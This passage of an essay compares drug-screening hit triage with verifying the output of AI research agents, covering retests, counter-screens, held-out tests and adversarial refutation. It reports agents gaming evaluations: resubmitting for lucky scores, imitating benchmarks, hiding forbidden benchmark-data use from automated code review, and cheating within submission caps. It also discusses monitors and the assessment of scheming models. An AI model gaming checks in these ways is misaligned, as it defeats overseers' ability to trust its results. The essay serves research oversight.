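The last step would belong at the end even if it were free, because the team must not adjust anything to pass it.

Writing the pass rules early makes it harder for a team to carry on with a failing project. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* warns that screening projects can build up so much momentum that it becomes hard to admit defeat, and advises teams to set strict decision points early and enforce them. It counts quickly finding out that a project has no useful compounds as a success.

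In *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) tested a machine-learning rule on data from Cell Painting, a method that photographs stained cells to record how compounds change them. The rule chose which of 11,265 compounds should get two extra wells, and it could replace the laboratory's fixed plan only if it met seven criteria. It met six but failed the one that limited the share of chosen compounds that did not need the extra wells. The upper end of the uncertainty range for that share had to be within 35%. The team estimated the share at 34.6%, with an upper end of 38.0%, so the fixed plan stayed in place. With 595 compounds chosen, the estimate would have had to be below about 32% to pass.

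The refusal probably did little harm. About 65% of the compounds the rule chose benefited from extra wells, compared with 56% of the whole library, so the rule was only slightly better than choosing at random. It also chose very few compounds, and found only about 6% of all those that would have benefited.

### Real gains that the checks lose

In the 700-change example, about 12 candidates remain after the counter-screens, and 68% of them are real gains. But six of the 14 real gains have been lost, nearly half of them in the first test. The ones lost in the first test never appeared on any hit list.

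| After this step | Real gains left | False gains left | Share that is real | False gains removed per real gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 11.2 | 60.6 | 16% | |
| Retest | 9.0 | 24.0 | 27% | 16.3 |
| Counter-screens | 8.1 | 3.9 | 68% | 22.5 |
| Orthogonal test | 6.5 | 0.4 | 94% | 2.2 |

The last column shows when each check is worth running, ignoring the cost of the check itself. The counter-screens are worth running unless the value of a real gain is more than 22 times the cost of pursuing a false one. The orthogonal test is worth running only if that value is less than about twice the cost.

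A drug project will usually want the orthogonal test, because a false hit can occupy chemists for years. So will a team that is about to announce a result, start a large training run or decide that a model is safe. But a team that just wants a slightly faster small program can leave a false gain in the code if it does no harm, and may lose more by throwing out real improvements. Losing real gains also matters more when they are rare. If an agent finds only one, a procedure that discards half of real gains has an even chance of discarding it.

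A team can lose fewer real gains by making its early tests more sensitive. Raising the power of the retest from 80% to 95% takes about 75% more runs. In the example, about 9.6 real gains would then survive the counter-screens instead of 8.1, and the share of the list that is real would hardly change.

*Inhibition of Neural Crest Cell Migration by Strobilurin Fungicides* shows the risk of minimal testing in the first stage. The researchers first tested 115 compounds for effects on cell movement, using one replicate at only the highest concentration. They excluded 46 that appeared to have no effect, but caution that this stage may have missed some real effects and suggest a more sensitive threshold for future screens.

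Other researchers avoid discarding compounds on weak evidence. *Quantitative high-throughput screening assays* describes a search for compounds that stop the proteins SIRPα and CD47 from binding to each other. The team made little use of structural filters because they might remove good compounds. Instead, it designed a matching primary screen and counter-screen and judged compounds by the measurements. *The essential roles of chemistry* recommends flagging suspicious compounds rather than discarding them outright. Simple filters can remove drugs that bond permanently to their target, for example.

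### Who should judge the results

*The essential roles of chemistry* argues that biologists and medicinal chemists must work together from before the screen until well after it. Chemists can help design the assay and the orthogonal test before the main run, and they can spot structural problems that a compound's score does not reveal. The article draws on two practitioners' experience, not on a comparison of teams with and without chemists. It also concedes that nobody can evaluate a triage objectively without knowing which discarded compounds were good.

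Its best example is a paper on compounds that block Keap1 from binding Nrf2. Three of the four compounds it presented as most potent matched PAINS alerts, and the fourth closely resembled one. A fairly simple literature search turned up earlier work, not mentioned in the paper, showing that close relatives of two of the four can interfere with assays through redox chemistry.

Without this knowledge, a team can even mistake an artifact for steady progress. If the team buys compounds structurally similar to a false hit, their scores may vary systematically with their structure, as they would for a real inhibitor. *The essential roles of chemistry* calls this a "structure-interference relationship". Similarly, an agent refining an exploit could produce a series of versions that each score a little better than the last.

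This suggests that the people judging an agent's results need to know the research field, the benchmark and the benchmark's usual failures. They should also help choose the orthogonal test before the search. The former Pfizer site in Ann Arbor gave triage to a single group of about 30 specialists. Because the group saw the same library tested against many targets, it could recognize compounds that kept causing trouble. One group that reviewed all of a company's agent searches might learn to recognize recurring exploits in the same way.

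Expert judgment has limits too. Medicinal chemists disagree about which compounds look promising, and *TASTE* found that AI safety researchers barely agreed about proposals before discussing them. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

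Experts may also reject something that works because it looks strange, so they are more useful for finding out how a result could be wrong than for guessing whether it is right. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method they call "alien", Overlap Density, trains the strong model on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the model's own internal grouping of the data. It scored 0.75, against 0.23 for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. That is a search score, so it may be inflated, but a reviewer who judged ideas by plausibility might never have tested the method.

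### Agents can adapt to a check

An agent that sees why a change failed a check can alter the change until it passes. A compound has the same effect on an assay whether or not anyone has added a counter-screen, although chemists can select for an artifact by accident, as the makers of PTC124 may have done.

Suppose the counter-screens in the example catch 90% of artifacts, and the agent may submit up to five versions of each change. If each version of an artifact has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Nearly all the real gains pass as well. With the same check, the share of the list that is real then falls from 68% to about 45%.

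Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 records of their agents' work on the ten alignment failures, and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some built training data to imitate the benchmark. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that the method would pass the automated review of its code. This last kind of cheating attacks the check itself and has no real counterpart among compounds.

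Limiting an agent's access to the checks may not be enough to prevent cheating. Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of scored submissions suppressed cheating only at very low limits, around ten in hundreds of hours of search. At more practical limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and cheated in the same ways. It is probably safer to keep the later checks out of the search entirely, and the agent can still get feedback on unintentional bugs from the earlier ones.

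Training can produce a similar effect even if the agent never sees the check. The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on human approval rewards work that looks correct to reviewers. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

### Cheap reruns and unfamiliar errors

In some ways, an agent's results are easier to check than a compound. Every test of a compound uses up some of the sample, and a new batch may differ from the old one. A team can rerun a program any number of times, and can undo a single edit without changing anything else. For small programs, retests and counter-screens therefore take so little time and compute that the team can run them on every hit.

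Outsiders often lack this advantage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems, most of them built on language models. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or detailed logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. The survey did not test whether the released code still works.

Screeners also know what to look for, because aggregation, fluorescence and other common artifacts recur across screens. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make errors that don't resemble human ones, such as naming a test file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not look for it.

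So far, though, many agent errors recur. The cheating that Chen and colleagues found fell mostly into the three kinds above. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. Ding and colleagues list weak baselines, unreproducible runs, invented citations and exaggerated novelty as documented problems. The broad classes of error seem fairly stable even though the particular tricks change with each task and patch, which is a reason to design checks around how an error arises, as a hidden split does, rather than around known tricks.

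To find errors that nobody has thought of, a team can ask another agent to try to refute the result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that every claim produced with an agent's help should come with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took too much time, but an agent can now attempt a refutation about as easily as it can produce an analysis.

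In one example, two agents analyzed US health survey data on vitamin D and depression. The one told to find a link reported that people with more vitamin D had slightly lower depression scores (p = 0.0006). The one told to find none reported no link (p = 0.855). Both made defensible choices, but the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first one's result. For vitamin D levels 10 nanomoles per liter higher, the first agent estimated depression scores 0.045 points lower, while the second agent's confidence interval ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. A refuting agent should therefore have to show that its test could have detected the effect.

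Fa and Culjak add that reanalyzing old data can't replace new experiments, which cost much more. In machine learning, a new experiment is often just another run, so their proposal is easier to follow there than in biology.

### Errors that agents share

A refuting agent built on the same model as the original agent may have the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents' work may be more correlated than the work of different people, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. They consider the case of ten papers that each suggest the next AI model is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden goal.

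As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that each study comes out reassuring 90% of the time if it is not and 50% of the time if it is. If ten independent studies are all reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.07%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass as often as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then 2.5%, and more studies of the same kind could not bring it below 2.4%.

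Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but don't measure how correlated agents' errors are. Screening also shows that a shared error can be easy to deal with once someone finds it. In the beta-lactamase screen, for example, detergent would have removed most of the aggregators.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts that readers would be so easily misled. The commenter argues that people who know AI-written research contains hidden errors will trust all of it less, so the main harm will be lost productivity. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. That seems plausible for research that people read at leisure, but a company deciding whether to release a model has to act on the evidence it has.

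### Research without a score

Hit triage starts from a measurement that a team can repeat, but many research questions have no such measurement. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Whether an experiment provides any evidence about how a more advanced model will behave is a fuzzy question, and human judgment may be systematically wrong about it.

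Such questions often lack a positive control as well. A screener can put a known inhibitor on every plate, but nobody has a confirmed example of a highly capable scheming model. Researchers can train a model to behave deceptively and check that their test detects it, but they must again judge whether that model resembles a real case.

Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is worse in alignment than in most of science, where later work usually exposes mistakes. If a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous model, the correction may come too late.

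Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment work because, he argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), much of it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objects that AI capabilities work can ultimately be checked against objective measures such as revenue, while evaluating alignment work depends on fallible human judgment.

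Expert grading of open-ended work, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study of two unpublished papers, is slow because each paper needs the right experts and days of review. The agents in that study also got AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. None of the dozens of reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach, even though they had more than half of their model budget left. An automated reviewer can find real faults, but someone still has to decide when to abandon the project.

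The survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that this gap is common. Checks are strongest where an agent runs code and weakest where someone has to decide what is worth studying or whether a result is valid. Nine of the 24 systems used their results to choose the next step. Only one, a 2020 materials-research platform that did not use a language model, chose its next step based on an outside measurement. These classifications are rough, since a second reader agreed with the first on only half of a sample of the autonomy ratings.

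### When a held-out score may be enough

For tasks that have a score, some researchers think a good held-out test makes most of these checks unnecessary. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research on such problems is "already practical", and that the bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues' argument. On these tasks, whether a fix works is measured with a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human.

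Their results partly support this. The best method for each of the ten failures also worked on a hidden benchmark, and nobody had to establish which of the roughly 150 other methods were real improvements. A team that needs only one good program can likewise test its best candidate once on new data and ignore the rest.

But Chen and colleagues still did triage, much of it before the training run. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which the system froze before any result came in. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden data and other shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The scoring program would only score methods that had passed these checks, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden data. Under the cost formula, reading code takes few enough resources to come before even the first test.

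A method can also do well on the held-out test and still fall short in ways the test does not measure. Each of Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks tested for one failure, so they had to check separately that a method had not damaged general abilities such as math or following instructions. Wen and colleagues' method did well on held-out chat data but gave no clear gain in production training.

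The savings are still large where a score can be trusted. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. A researcher's eight-hour day therefore costs about as much as 300 agent-hours, excluding GPUs, so it makes sense to save human review for the few results that pass the automated checks.
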